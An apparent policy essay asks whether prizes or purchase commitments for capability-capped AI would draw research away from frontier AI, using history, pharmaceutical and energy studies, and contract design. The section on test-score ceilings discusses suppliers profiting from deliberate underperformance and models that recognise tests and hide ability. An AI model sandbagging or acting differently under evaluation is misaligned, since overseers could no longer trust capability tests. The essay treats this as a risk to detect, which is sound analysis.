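The Great Exhibition of 1851 in London shows how hard it is to tell from a rise in one field whether prizes redirected research. Juries awarded medals to exhibits that already existed. Afterward, US patenting in the prize-winning technologies rose by 40% compared with the other exhibits. The increase remains after adjusting for earlier trends and patent quality. A comparison with technologies that appeared on the front page of *Scientific American* suggests that publicity explains much of the effect.

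But new invention and redirected invention can both produce a 40% gap. Suppose two technologies each produce 100 patents a year and only one wins a medal. If the winner rises to 140 and the other stays at 100, all the extra invention is new and r is 0. If inventors who produce 17 patents a year switch from the loser to the winner, the totals become 117 and 83, also a gap of about 40%, but r is 1. Comparing winners with losers shows about the same gap in both cases, so the Crystal Palace result is compatible with anything from pure expansion to complete redirection.

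Modern science prizes raise the same difficulty. Kudymowa and colleagues consider the evidence for recognition prizes, which honour past work, stronger than the evidence for inducement prizes. They cite especially Jin, Ma and Uzzi's research on how scientific topics grow after one of their researchers wins a prize. Within ten years, prize-winning topics produced about 40% more papers than comparable topics and attracted about 37% more new scientists. Some of those newcomers would probably have worked on something else, so this is decent evidence that prestige can move researchers between subjects. The figures don't measure what the other subjects lost, though Kudymowa and colleagues warn that prizes may draw attention away from other work.

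The Royal Society of Arts is a less encouraging precedent. It offered medals and cash for inventions in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and at first refused to reward anything patented. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of its prizes, found that inventors whose work was valuable in the marketplace typically patented it and ignored the prizes. Frontier laboratories are in much the same position because they already have a very profitable use for their researchers, so a prize is most likely to appeal to people without such a profitable alternative.

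### Who enters modern prizes, and who gets paid

The best-known modern prizes mostly attracted outsiders. Challenge Works summarises research by Kay on two space contests, the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE and the $2 million Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge. Of the 26 teams that entered the Ansari XPRIZE, 18 did not traditionally work in the field. The lunar lander contest drew mainly small independent groups, including people from software. Kay concluded that the Ansari prize sped up research already under way, while the lunar lander contest started new research in a narrow area where nobody had been active.

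Both contests appear to have expanded research. Teams spent more than $100 million in total on the first and about $20 million on the second, roughly ten times the prize money each time. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that large inducement prizes typically attract two to ten times their value in private money. That is a bargain for an ordinary sponsor, but at ten to one, a buyer who wants to slow frontier AI would draw in ten dollars of new research spending for every dollar paid, and all of it could come from outside the frontier laboratories.

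The sponsor also has good reasons to welcome outsiders. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani studied 9,661 software contests. According to Challenge Works, they found that extra competitors made the average entry worse but an exceptional one more likely, and that the second effect outweighed the first on uncertain problems that drew on several fields. Designing useful AI under a tight limit is probably such a problem. A sponsor who wanted the best capped system would therefore open the contest to everyone, while one who wanted to redirect research would care mainly about whether a few large companies reassigned their staff.

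Sponsors usually end up paying somebody. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 announced inducement prizes, 15 of them run by the XPRIZE foundation. By its count, as of December 2024, 12 had been awarded, one had been partly awarded, two had never been awarded and three were still running. The median time from launch to award was three years. One of the three running contests, for carbon removal, has since paid out. *Elon Musk-backed XPRIZE just doled out $100 million to carbon-removal startups* (Webber, 2025) reported a $50 million grand prize for a company that spreads crushed rock on farmers' fields.

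Twelve full awards from 15 finished contests is a good record, but the list is a set of examples rather than a random sample, and one of its entries is Kaggle, a website that hosts hundreds of separate competitions. The nine XPRIZEs that paid in full took a median of four years, which is a long time in AI. Commercial progress can overtake a target even in slower fields. XPRIZE cancelled one of the two unpaid prizes, for cheap and accurate genome sequencing, in 2013 because companies were already cutting the cost without it.

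A paid prize also shows only that somebody reached the target. Cuéllar and colleagues want prizes of $1 million or more for 18 goals in beneficial AI, and the record of past prizes gives them some reason to expect winners. But that record doesn't show what winners would have done without the prizes.

### A prize withheld

XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion, a $15 million contest for substitutes for chicken breast or fish fillet, is a rare case in which entrants described what they gave up. AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize* describes the dispute. The contest opened in December 2020 and chose 28 semi-finalists in 2021. A rule added partway through gave the main sponsor, an Abu Dhabi government body, 90 days of first refusal over entrants' investment and licensing deals. Several companies left in early 2023, complaining that no venture-backed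 firm could accept it. Six teams reached the final in July 2024, but in September XPRIZE told them that nobody would receive the $10 million set aside for the top three places.

Four finalists replied that they had met every pass/fail requirement and that the rules then awarded the money to the three highest-scoring teams. Kantha Shelke, one of the judges, said that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant answered that the published guidelines didn't contain one. XPRIZE (2024) praised the teams' progress, noted that it had paid out $3 million at the semi-final stage, and said that its judges had "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to declare a winner.

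Whoever was right about the rules, the dispute is an example of the danger Clancy and colleagues see in vague targets. A contract for AI that a panel judges to be "safe" or "limited" would carry the same danger. The mid-contest rule also drove away the companies with the best alternatives, and frontier laboratories have better alternatives than almost anyone.

An anonymous and understandably angry contestant told AgFunderNews that many of the teams had diverted resources from market-ready products to products designed for the competition. Matching the protein content of meat, for instance, could spoil the taste. This is real redirection, although the evidence comes from a single source. The companies involved were small enough that a few million dollars was a lot of money to them, and they moved effort from one version of a meat substitute to another.

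### AI contests with a limit on resources

Several AI contests already restrict what entrants can use, which makes them the closest existing test of paying for capped systems. Like the supervisor contest Delaney proposed, they cap inputs rather than ability, so an entrant wins by getting the most ability from limited inputs.

The ARC Prize, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop launched in 2024, has the most money. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other. Entrants submit a program to Kaggle, which runs it on a fixed set of processors for at most 12 hours with no internet connection, so the program can't pass the puzzles to a frontier model. Because the organisers control the machine, they can enforce these limits far more easily than a buyer could inside a laboratory.

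The 2025 contest offered a grand prize of $700,000 for a score of 85%, along with smaller prizes for the best scores and papers. Nobody won the grand prize. A team from Nvidia, the chip company, came first with 24%, using a small open model that it trained on artificial puzzles and then on each test puzzle. The top paper award went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a Samsung researcher, for a network of only 7 million parameters that repeatedly improves its answer. The limit attracted inventive work, some of it from employees of very large companies, but not from teams building the leading general models.

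Frontier laboratories responded to the ARC puzzles but ignored the contest's limit. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% on the first version of the puzzles, and about 88% when it used far more computation. The best prize-winning entry under the contest's rules that year scored about 54% on a similar set. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have since quoted ARC scores when releasing new models. Publicity seems to have attracted the laboratories, as it attracted inventors to farm machinery, but it drew them towards better general reasoning, which is frontier research. A sponsor that publicises a test while letting companies advertise scores achieved outside the limit could easily speed up the work it wants to slow.

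BabyLM, an academic contest that began in 2023, has entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category, because a child learns a language from roughly that much speech and text, while commercial models are trained on trillions of words. The main reward is publication and standing among researchers. University of Oslo researchers won in 2023 with a model in which training determines which earlier layers each layer draws on. They won again in 2024 by training one model both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones.

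The organisers found in 2024 that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher. The rules limited how many words a model could train on but not how many times it could train on them, so entrants with more computing power could gain an advantage. In 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes through the data. A buyer who caps one resource can expect suppliers to use more of the others.

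In the third contest, at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference, entrants had 24 hours to adapt an approved open model on one graphics processor. The goal was to do well on a range of tasks, some of them hidden from entrants. The winners used standard software and put most of their effort into choosing good training examples. Many of the top entries did much better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones, which suggests that they were overfitted to the public tasks.

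The one-day limit applied only to the last step of training. The winning entries started from models that the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba had trained with far more computation. Paying for capped systems under similar rules would increase demand for large base models and give the companies that train them no reason to train fewer.

Entrants to these three contests were mostly academics, independent programmers and small teams, with some staff from large technology companies. Most had not been employed by frontier laboratories, and none of the contests is known to have caused such a laboratory to reassign researchers. This is weak evidence that prizes don't redirect research, since the prizes were tiny by a laboratory's standards and nobody designed them to attract one. A commitment a thousand times larger might persuade a laboratory to reassign researchers, but these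 contests don't show that it would.

Methods developed under a limit can also be used in larger systems. The clearest example comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a related informal contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight processors. In 2024 Keller Jordan and collaborators developed Muon there, a training method that adjusts a network's weights more efficiently than the usual one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, and OpenAI hired Jordan.

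## When demand shifts, does research leave one field for another?

The contests in farm machinery and AI involved fairly small sums. A large commitment to buy capped AI would be more like a lasting change in demand. Economists have studied many such changes, caused by ageing populations, health policy, fuel prices and military budgets. Much of their work tests the theory of directed technical change, which holds that companies invent in the fields where they expect the most profit.

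### How profit steers invention

The version best known in climate policy comes from Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. Their model economy runs on a clean input and a dirty input, and each scientist chooses which of the two to improve. Rewritten for limited systems (L) and frontier systems (F), the profit from research on one relative to the other is

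Π_L / Π_F = (η_L / η_F) × (p_L / p_F)^(1/(1−α)) × (N_L / N_F) × (A_L / A_F)

Here η is the chance that a researcher succeeds, p is the product's price, N is the number of workers who use the technology (a measure of its market), and A is the quality of the existing technology. The constant α, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production relies on the machines that researchers improve.

A purchase commitment affects price and market size, but it can do little to change the last term, which favours the more advanced field because a researcher there improves something already good. A 5% improvement to a product that earns $1 billion is worth more than a 5% improvement to one that earns $10 million.

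Progress in a field makes its systems cheaper to supply, which makes further research there less profitable, but customers also buy more of them, which makes it more profitable. The extra sales matter more than the lower cost when limited and frontier systems are substitutes, and research then keeps going to whichever field is ahead. If a researcher earns a laboratory five times as much working on frontier systems as on limited ones, a buyer has to multiply the profit from limited systems by five before the laboratory is indifferent between them. If the gap grows to ten to one while the buyer is still raising money, the buyer has to multiply that profit by ten.

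### A better ratio with no smaller frontier

The formula gives a ratio, but a buyer who wants to slow the frontier needs the amount of frontier research to fall. Suppose 100 researchers work on frontier systems and 20 on limited ones, and a commitment adds 20 to the smaller group.

| | Frontier | Limited | Frontier researchers per limited researcher | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the commitment | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | |
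| The laboratory moves 20 people | 80 | 40 | 2.0 | 1 |
| The laboratory hires 20 people | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 0 |
| It hires 20, and profits pay for 10 more at the frontier | 110 | 40 | 2.75 | −0.5 |

The ratio improves in all three cases, including the one in which the frontier team grows.

What happens in practice depends on whether researchers are scarce, and theorists have often settled that by assumption. The climate model has a fixed number of scientists, so everyone who takes up clean research leaves dirty research, and r has to be 1. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, assume the opposite for the drug industry. In their model, companies can buy as much research as they like at a constant cost, and yearly research spending on drug j comes to

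z_j = π_j − i/δ_j

where π_j is the yearly profit of the company with the best drug of that type, i is the interest rate, and δ_j is the rate at which a dollar of research produces new drugs. If the profit rises by $10 million a year, so does research on that drug. No other drug's market appears in the formula, so nothing else falls and r has to be 0.

Other climate economists have split the same way. In *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, Popp and Newell (2009) point out that Nordhaus assumes a fixed supply of research labour. In his model, new energy research therefore fully replaces other research, and the benefit to climate policy is small. Buonanno and colleagues assume no crowding out and get a larger benefit. Both models are respectable, but neither is evidence about which assumption is right.

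The model of AI's electricity use in *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) has a similar gap between ratio and level. A policymaker builds renewable capacity, and a developer then decides how capable an AI model to build. If the market value of extra capability grows at least as fast as the energy it needs, more clean power leads the developer to build a more capable one, and some of the electricity still comes from fossil fuels. Limited AI could affect frontier research in the same way if it helped laboratories write code or design chips more cheaply.

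### Research follows demand for finished products

It is hard to test whether demand causes invention, because a good new drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn got around this by using the ageing of the American baby boom generation, which drug companies did not cause. They divided drugs into 33 categories, worked out how spending on each varied with age, and held that pattern fixed to calculate how each potential market changed between 1970 and 2000 as age groups grew, shrank and got richer. In that period US regulators approved 2,203 drugs that were not generic copies. A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more of these drugs.

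The large rise in approvals was roughly proportional to the rise in sales, because a 1% increase in the potential market went with an increase of about 4% in the actual market. The result held after controlling for public research funding, deaths from each disease and earlier trends. But when antibiotics were excluded, the estimate fell to 1.7 and was no longer statistically significant.

The method removes anything that raised or lowered approvals in every category at once. It can therefore show that drugs for the middle-aged gained on drugs for the young, but not whether total research grew, and it gives no value for r.

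Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied something closer to a purchase commitment. Three American policies between 1986 and 1993 made vaccines against certain diseases more profitable. The government recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, Medicare (public health insurance, mainly for older people) began to cover flu vaccination in full, and a compensation fund protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. All three aimed to increase the use of existing vaccines, and the industry does not seem to have anticipated them.

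Finkelstein compared vaccines affected by the policies with vaccines for up to 26 diseases that the policies did not affect. Companies started 1.2 to 1.3 more clinical trials a year for each affected disease, from a base of about 0.5. The increase lasted until the data ended in 1999, so companies were probably not just bringing forward trials they had already planned. After a policy had been in place for seven years, more vaccines also won approval.

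Vaccine makers spent about 6 cents a year more on research for each extra dollar of yearly sales they expected. At that rate, a commitment worth $1 billion a year to suppliers of capped AI would add about $60 million a year in research spending. AI laboratories might respond more strongly than vaccine makers, but most of the money probably still wouldn't go to research.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response than Acemoglu and Linn did. They analyzed sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007, using population, national income and deaths from disease to isolate changes in market size that new drugs had not caused. A 10% larger market led to 2.3% more drugs with a new active ingredient, or one more such drug for every $2.5 billion of additional revenue.

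### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts as the market. Acemoglu and Linn measured the potential market, and their 4% response falls to roughly 1% when measured against actual sales, which is still about four times the response Dubois and colleagues found. The use of American data may explain some of the rest, since profit margins on drugs have generally been higher in the United States than elsewhere. The measure of innovation also matters. Starting a clinical trial is much easier than finishing a drug, so the number of trials Finkelstein counted could rise quickly without an equal rise in useful vaccines. She concludes that for most of the affected diseases the extra research was socially wasteful, because companies were mainly taking sales from one another.

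Competition also weakens the link between demand and products. Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which companies sell drugs that suit different patients. The number of drugs the market can support is

N = √(mt / 2K)

where m is the number of potential customers, t measures how much they mind taking a drug that suits them less well, and K is the cost of developing a drug. Four times as many customers support only twice as many drugs, because the extra competition pushes prices down. Falling prices can't explain a weak response to revenue itself, though. For that, the cost of each new drug has to rise as the market grows, either because companies spend more on quality or because they run out of easy ideas.

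The number of new products is a poor guide to how much research a buyer has moved, because research spending can rise much faster than the product count if each product takes more work than the last.

The response also seems weaker at earlier stages of research. Finkelstein found no clear effect on animal trials or patents, though her data on both were less reliable. Acemoglu and Linn found no significant link between patents and the size of the American market, although they did find one with the combined markets of rich countries. Blume-Kohout and Sood estimated that, after Medicare began to subsidise prescription drugs under Part D, a 1% larger market brought 2.8% more early-stage clinical trials. But in *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research over the following decade.

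Like the pneumococcal pilot, these studies are most convincing as evidence that demand helps bring known ideas to market. A buyer of capped AI could prompt a lot of testing, adaptation and distillation without changing what researchers developing new methods work on. The divide between these two kinds of work may be less sharp in AI, because the same company often does both and a discovery can reach customers in months, whereas a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years.

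### What the extra research displaced

Popp and Newell tested for displacement directly, first by checking whether American industries that did little energy research cut their budgets when energy research rose elsewhere in the economy. They found no sign of this from 1973 to 1997, so the money for the added energy research does not seem to have come from unrelated industries. The results for industries that did a lot of energy research were too imprecise to settle much.

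Popp and Newell then counted patents at 31 publicly traded firms active in alternative energy. Each additional energy patent was associated with slightly more than one fewer patent of other kinds, which would mean complete displacement. However, the estimate was statistically significant in only some versions of the calculation, and the variables they used to separate cause from effect were weak. They found no clear displacement at 13 car companies. Those firms were larger and probably found it easier to raise money, which may explain the result, but 13 companies are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

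Which research firms gave up matters as much as how much they gave up. Popp and Newell found evidence, which they rightly call only suggestive, that alternative energy research displaced research on oil refining and drilling. That would help climate policy, because refining and drilling both increase the supply of fossil fuels. At the 12 oil refiners in the sample, alternative energy tended to take a larger share of patents in the years when refining took a smaller one (a correlation of −0.70), and the same was true of well drilling from 1973 to 1987 (−0.65). But shares always add up to 100%, so if one rises, another has to fall. The numbers of patents in all these categories tended to rise and fall together, though the link between alternative energy and refining was one of the weakest.

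Regulation has sometimes redirected research more clearly. Popp and Newell cite a survey by Roediger-Schluga of Austrian firms that faced new limits on volatile organic compounds, a group of polluting chemicals. Most of the firms had cancelled or postponed other research projects to make room for environmental ones. Unlike a laboratory that receives an offer to buy, these firms had to comply.

The best evidence that research on an unwanted technology fell comes from cars. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) used several decades of car patents from 80 countries, concentrating on inventions valuable enough to patent in Europe, Japan and the United States. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and each company has a different mix of customers across them. General Motors depends more on American fuel prices and Toyota more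 on Japanese ones, so the study could compare companies facing different prices in the same year.

When the fuel prices companies faced rose, they filed more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and fewer on combustion engines. Companies with a long record in combustion engines were also more likely to keep working on them, as the theory predicts, and the same was true of clean technology. Other firms influenced inventors too, who produced more clean patents in countries where those firms had already done so.

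In the car study, r was above 0, which is encouraging, but a higher fuel price works like a tax on petrol cars. It makes them less attractive to drivers, so improving them is less profitable. A promise to buy electric cars would reduce that profit only to the extent that they replaced petrol cars. The study is therefore better support for taxing the frontier than for paying for alternatives.

Government funding for research can even increase private research in the same industry. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France. They used changes in military research budgets to separate the effect of government funding from other influences on private research. When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, companies increased their own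 research spending there by 5% to 6%. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

The defence money was push funding, and these figures cover all private research in an industry or firm, so some projects may have shrunk while the total grew. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that paying for limited AI will shrink frontier research, because limited and frontier AI belong to the same industry. However, Popp and Newell found that federal funding slightly reduced companies' own research in industries that did a lot of energy work.

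Finkelstein found no sign that other vaccines lost research when the favoured ones gained it. Trials for the comparison diseases kept increasing, and the trend didn't shift when the policies began. She suggests that drug companies have plenty of capital and that more trials mainly require money and volunteers, although scientists may be in short supply for a while. Popp and Newell similarly expect displacement where firms can't finance every profitable project. The studies are fairly consistent if displacement depends on whether a firm can quickly get more of what its research needs.

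### Why a subsidy works better with a tax

Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous concluded that the best climate policy combines a tax on the dirty input with a subsidy for clean research. The tax reduces today's overuse of the dirty input, which happens because polluters don't pay for the damage they cause. The subsidy is needed as well because scientists ignore how much their work will help later researchers in the same field, so too many stay in the field that is already ahead.

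A government that used only the tax would have to set it high enough to discourage dirty research as well as pollution, which would reduce consumption more than necessary. If it used only the subsidy, scientists would move to clean research, but factories would keep using the dirty input until the clean one caught up. Using both also allows each to be smaller. In the earlier example, where frontier work paid five times as much, a tax that halved the frontier profit would mean the subsidy had to multiply the other profit by 2.5 instead of five.

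How long the policy has to last depends on how easily customers can replace one input with the other. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage change in relative use when relative prices change by 1%. If the elasticity is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is one third, a temporary subsidy can be enough, because the clean technology eventually becomes more advanced and scientists keep working on it without the subsidy. If it is between 1 and that threshold, a temporary subsidy still redirects research, but dirty production keeps growing because demand for both inputs rises as the economy gets richer. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the economy can avoid disaster only by giving up long-run growth.

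The result also assumes that the number of scientists is fixed, that the government can tell clean technology from dirty, and that an advance in one field does not improve the other. A buyer of capped AI can't take these assumptions for granted. Delay also makes switching harder, because the dirty technology improves while the government waits. A purchase commitment provides only the subsidy, so something like Aguirre's liability rules and limits on computation would have to take the place of the tax.

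In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2025) considers two competing technologies when nobody knows for certain which is harmful, and either may be. The market tends to put too much research into the leading one. Gans finds that making firms liable for harm afterwards is usually better than restricting a technology in advance, though this depends on how large the harm could be compared with the benefits. For AI, this is an argument for adding liability to a purchase scheme, but liability is a weak deterrent when the possible harm far exceeds what the company could pay.

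### How much of this applies to AI

Limited and frontier AI have much more in common than solar power and oil refining do, which should make it easier to shift research from one to the other. A petroleum engineer can't start designing solar cells next month, but someone who trains large models can train small ones on the same chips. If a laboratory can't quickly get more chips or experienced staff, new work on limited systems has to displace other work.

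But the laboratory probably values frontier research most, so it is more likely to take people from a minor product than from the team building its next leading model. The shortage may also be temporary, because a profitable contract helps pay for more chips and staff. It is reasonable to assume a fixed number of researchers in the first year of a commitment, but not by the tenth. This is a problem for a buyer who wants to draw researchers away from frontier work, because companies respond most to demand they expect to last. Acemoglu and Linn estimate that drug research responds to market changes 10 to 20 years before they happen.

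Limited systems may also replace frontier systems for some jobs but increase the need for them in others. A hospital with an excellent narrow system for reading scans may no longer need a general model for that job. But a company might use a small model for easy requests and pay for a frontier model to handle the hard ones, and a developer might need to distil the small model from a frontier one. In such cases, more demand for limited systems would increase demand for frontier systems, so a buyer who wants to steer research away from the frontier has good reason to prefer products that can do a whole job alone.

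The biggest difference from the climate model is that AI methods move easily between fields. Aghion and colleagues describe "grey" innovations, such as a more efficient combustion engine, which saves fuel on each trip but also makes petrol cars more attractive. Research on small AI models can be similarly grey, as with Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT speedrun.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Let s be the fraction of the work on limited systems that is equally useful at the frontier. If a commitment adds ΔL researchers to limited systems, the frontier loses r × ΔL of them but gets back s × ΔL in useful methods, so its effective research changes by

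(s − r) × ΔL

The payment slows the frontier only if r is larger than s. Suppose the commitment adds 20 researchers, r is 0.3 and s is 0.4. The frontier team loses six people but gains methods worth the work of eight, so the payment slightly speeds up the frontier even though the laboratory moved people away from it. Nobody appears to have measured s for AI. It could be close to zero for a narrow medical system but might well be larger than r for a small general language model.

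## Can a limit on capability be written into a contract and checked?

Vaccine buyers set minimum standards, such as 75% efficacy, in a target product profile, and a vaccine must meet them before anyone pays for it. A company shows that its vaccine meets them by running a trial, which it wants to succeed. A buyer of capped AI also needs minimum standards, or it will end up paying for useless products. But it has to set a maximum on capability as well, and a supplier paid for staying under that maximum has no reason to want its AI to do well when the limit is tested.

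### Why a maximum is harder to prove

A single success proves that a system can do something, whereas no number of failures quite proves that it can't. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 300 times to break into a test computer, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and p is the chance of success on each, the chance of 300 failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which drops below 5% once p is above about 1%. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the model succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts, but only with the instructions, tools and time it had in the test. Somebody with a better idea might get it to succeed straight away.

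A test can show that a supplier has broken a capability cap, but it can't fully prove that a supplier has complied. The contract therefore has to specify how thoroughly the evaluator must test for the capability before the buyer pays, and who bears the loss if it is discovered later.

### A limit on training computation

A clause on resources could read: "The supplier used no more than 2 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations to train the delivered model." That is a tenth of Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4. Engineers usually estimate the computation needed to train a language model as

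C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, counting repeats. A model with 20 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 1.8 × 10²⁴, just under the limit.

A buyer who receives the model file can count the parameters, but only the supplier knows how many tokens the model was trained on. An auditor could compare the supplier's figure with its machine records. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed, would reach the limit in about 58 days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would reach it in 14 hours, so a large laboratory could easily leave a second training run out of the project's records. To detect this, the auditor would have to see the records for all the company's chips.

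Laboratories sometimes show outsiders this kind of information. In 2026, Anthropic showed METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, information that included its training computation in each domain, according to a METR statement quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computation and training details among what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. So a buyer would probably have to trust an auditor's report of the number.

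Even an accurate count becomes a weaker limit over time because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same computation. If they halved the amount needed for a given result every year (an invented rate), after five years 2 × 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had required 6.4 × 10²⁵ at the start, about three times the amount used to train GPT-4. A buyer can more easily limit the extra ability that comes from long computation during inference, by running the model on its own machines and limiting the time per answer, as the organisers of the ARC Prize do.

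### Small models made from frontier models

Distillation makes the accounting harder. The small model (the student) learns from the answers of a large one (the teacher). These answers are usually cleaner and more relevant than ordinary web text, so the student learns more per operation than it would from the web alone.

Suppose a student model takes 10²⁴ operations to train, and the teacher model it was distilled from took 10²⁷. If the clause counts only the student's training, the student uses half of a 2 × 10²⁴ limit. If the clause also counts the teacher's training, the total is about 500 times the limit, and nobody could sell a model distilled from a large one.

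Counting only the student toward the limit has a serious drawback for a buyer who wants to slow the frontier. The best small model may well come from whoever has the best large one, so a contract for the most useful system under the limit rewards the owner of a frontier model. Because a better teacher also makes a better student, the laboratory has one more reason to train the next teacher. The redirected share r could then be negative.

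A stricter clause could forbid training on the outputs of any model above the limit. An auditor would have to trace where the training data came from, and even an honest supplier couldn't promise to have kept out all AI-written text, because the web now contains so much of it. A realistic version would forbid only deliberate use, and the auditor would check compliance through the supplier's records and interviews with its staff. The restriction would make small models worse or more expensive for the buyer.

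The ban would leave frontier laboratories with another advantage, because a laboratory could keep its strongest model's answers out of the training data and still have that model write the training code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, in Mowshowitz's summary, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

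### A limit on scope

A hospital's contract might include a clause on scope such as "The system accepts only chest X-rays and returns only findings from the attached list." The hospital can check this fairly well by sending the system other images or written requests and seeing whether it processes them. The hospital can also inspect the software that handles inputs and outputs.

However, a supplier can put a general model behind a narrow interface. The hospital gets what it ordered, and perhaps a safer product than an open-ended chatbot, but its money helps fund the general model. To prevent this, the clause would have to cover the model itself, for example by requiring the supplier to train it only on medical images and reports, which again raises the problem of tracing training data. The buyer could instead ask an evaluator to test the model without the interface and confirm that it is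 bad at law, programming and conversation, but this amounts to a ceiling on measured capability.

Clauses that require a person's approval before the system acts have a different weakness. The buyer can confirm from the software and its logs that the system always requests approval, but can't easily make people read the requests, and a busy office may end up approving everything.

### A ceiling on test scores

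A clause on measured capability might read: "In tests by an evaluator the buyer chooses, the system completes fewer than half of the software tasks that take a skilled programmer one hour. This remains true after the evaluator has spent up to $1 million on better tools and further training."

The second sentence matters because a model's score depends on the software around it. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI model host Hugging Face, warns that a better harness, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests the model without a harness may therefore pass a product that exceeds the ceiling once a customer connects it to tools. Further training can also add ability, and if the supplier hands over the model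 file, anyone who has it can try this. If the supplier keeps the file and runs the model itself, it could replace the model after the test, so the buyer would need to repeat the test without warning.

Paying for a low score reverses the usual incentives. Developers normally want high scores, so buyers worry about models that have been trained for the test. When payment depends on a low score, that worry goes away, but a supplier gains if its model performs below its real ability, or if nobody looks hard for the best way to use it. The model's own behaviour can also mislead testers. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, warns that a model capable of deception may behave differently if it recognises a test, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding this.

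Evaluators have some ways to look for deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and having OpenAI answer a checklist of assurances about the model and the tests. The reasoning review helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely. This is useful evidence, but both methods depend heavily on the developer's cooperation, and OpenAI was not selling GPT-5 under a contract that paid for a low score.

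A buyer could reduce the problem by holding back part of the price for several years and offering some of it to anyone who shows that the product exceeds the capability limit. This would give outsiders a reason to look for hidden ability and the supplier a reason to look for it first.

Measurements of capability are rough. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical, by about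 as much as people normally differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. A model measured at one hour could then have a true horizon of 26 minutes or 2.3 hours, a difference large enough for a supplier and a buyer to dispute.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A ceiling of 5 minutes would therefore be nearly the same as one of 25 minutes, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours would permit a much more capable system.

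Low ceilings have one advantage, which is that evaluators already have many tasks well above them. Testing near the frontier requires expensive new tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million.

### How quickly a ceiling ages

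Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. A five-year contract lasts 60 months. If the rate held, the frontier would move by a factor of

2^(60/3.6) ≈ 104,000

or roughly tenfold every year. Consider two possible ceilings, both set at a tenth of the frontier on the day of signing. One stays at 2.7 hours, while the other remains at a tenth of whatever the frontier has become.

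| Years after signing | Frontier | Fixed ceiling as a share of the frontier | Relative ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 1/10 | 2.7 hours |
| 1 | 270 hours | 1/100 | 27 hours |
| 2 | 2,700 hours | 1/1,000 | 270 hours |
| 3 | 28,000 hours | 1/10,000 | 2,800 hours |
| 5 | 2.8 million hours | 1/1,000,000 | 280,000 hours |

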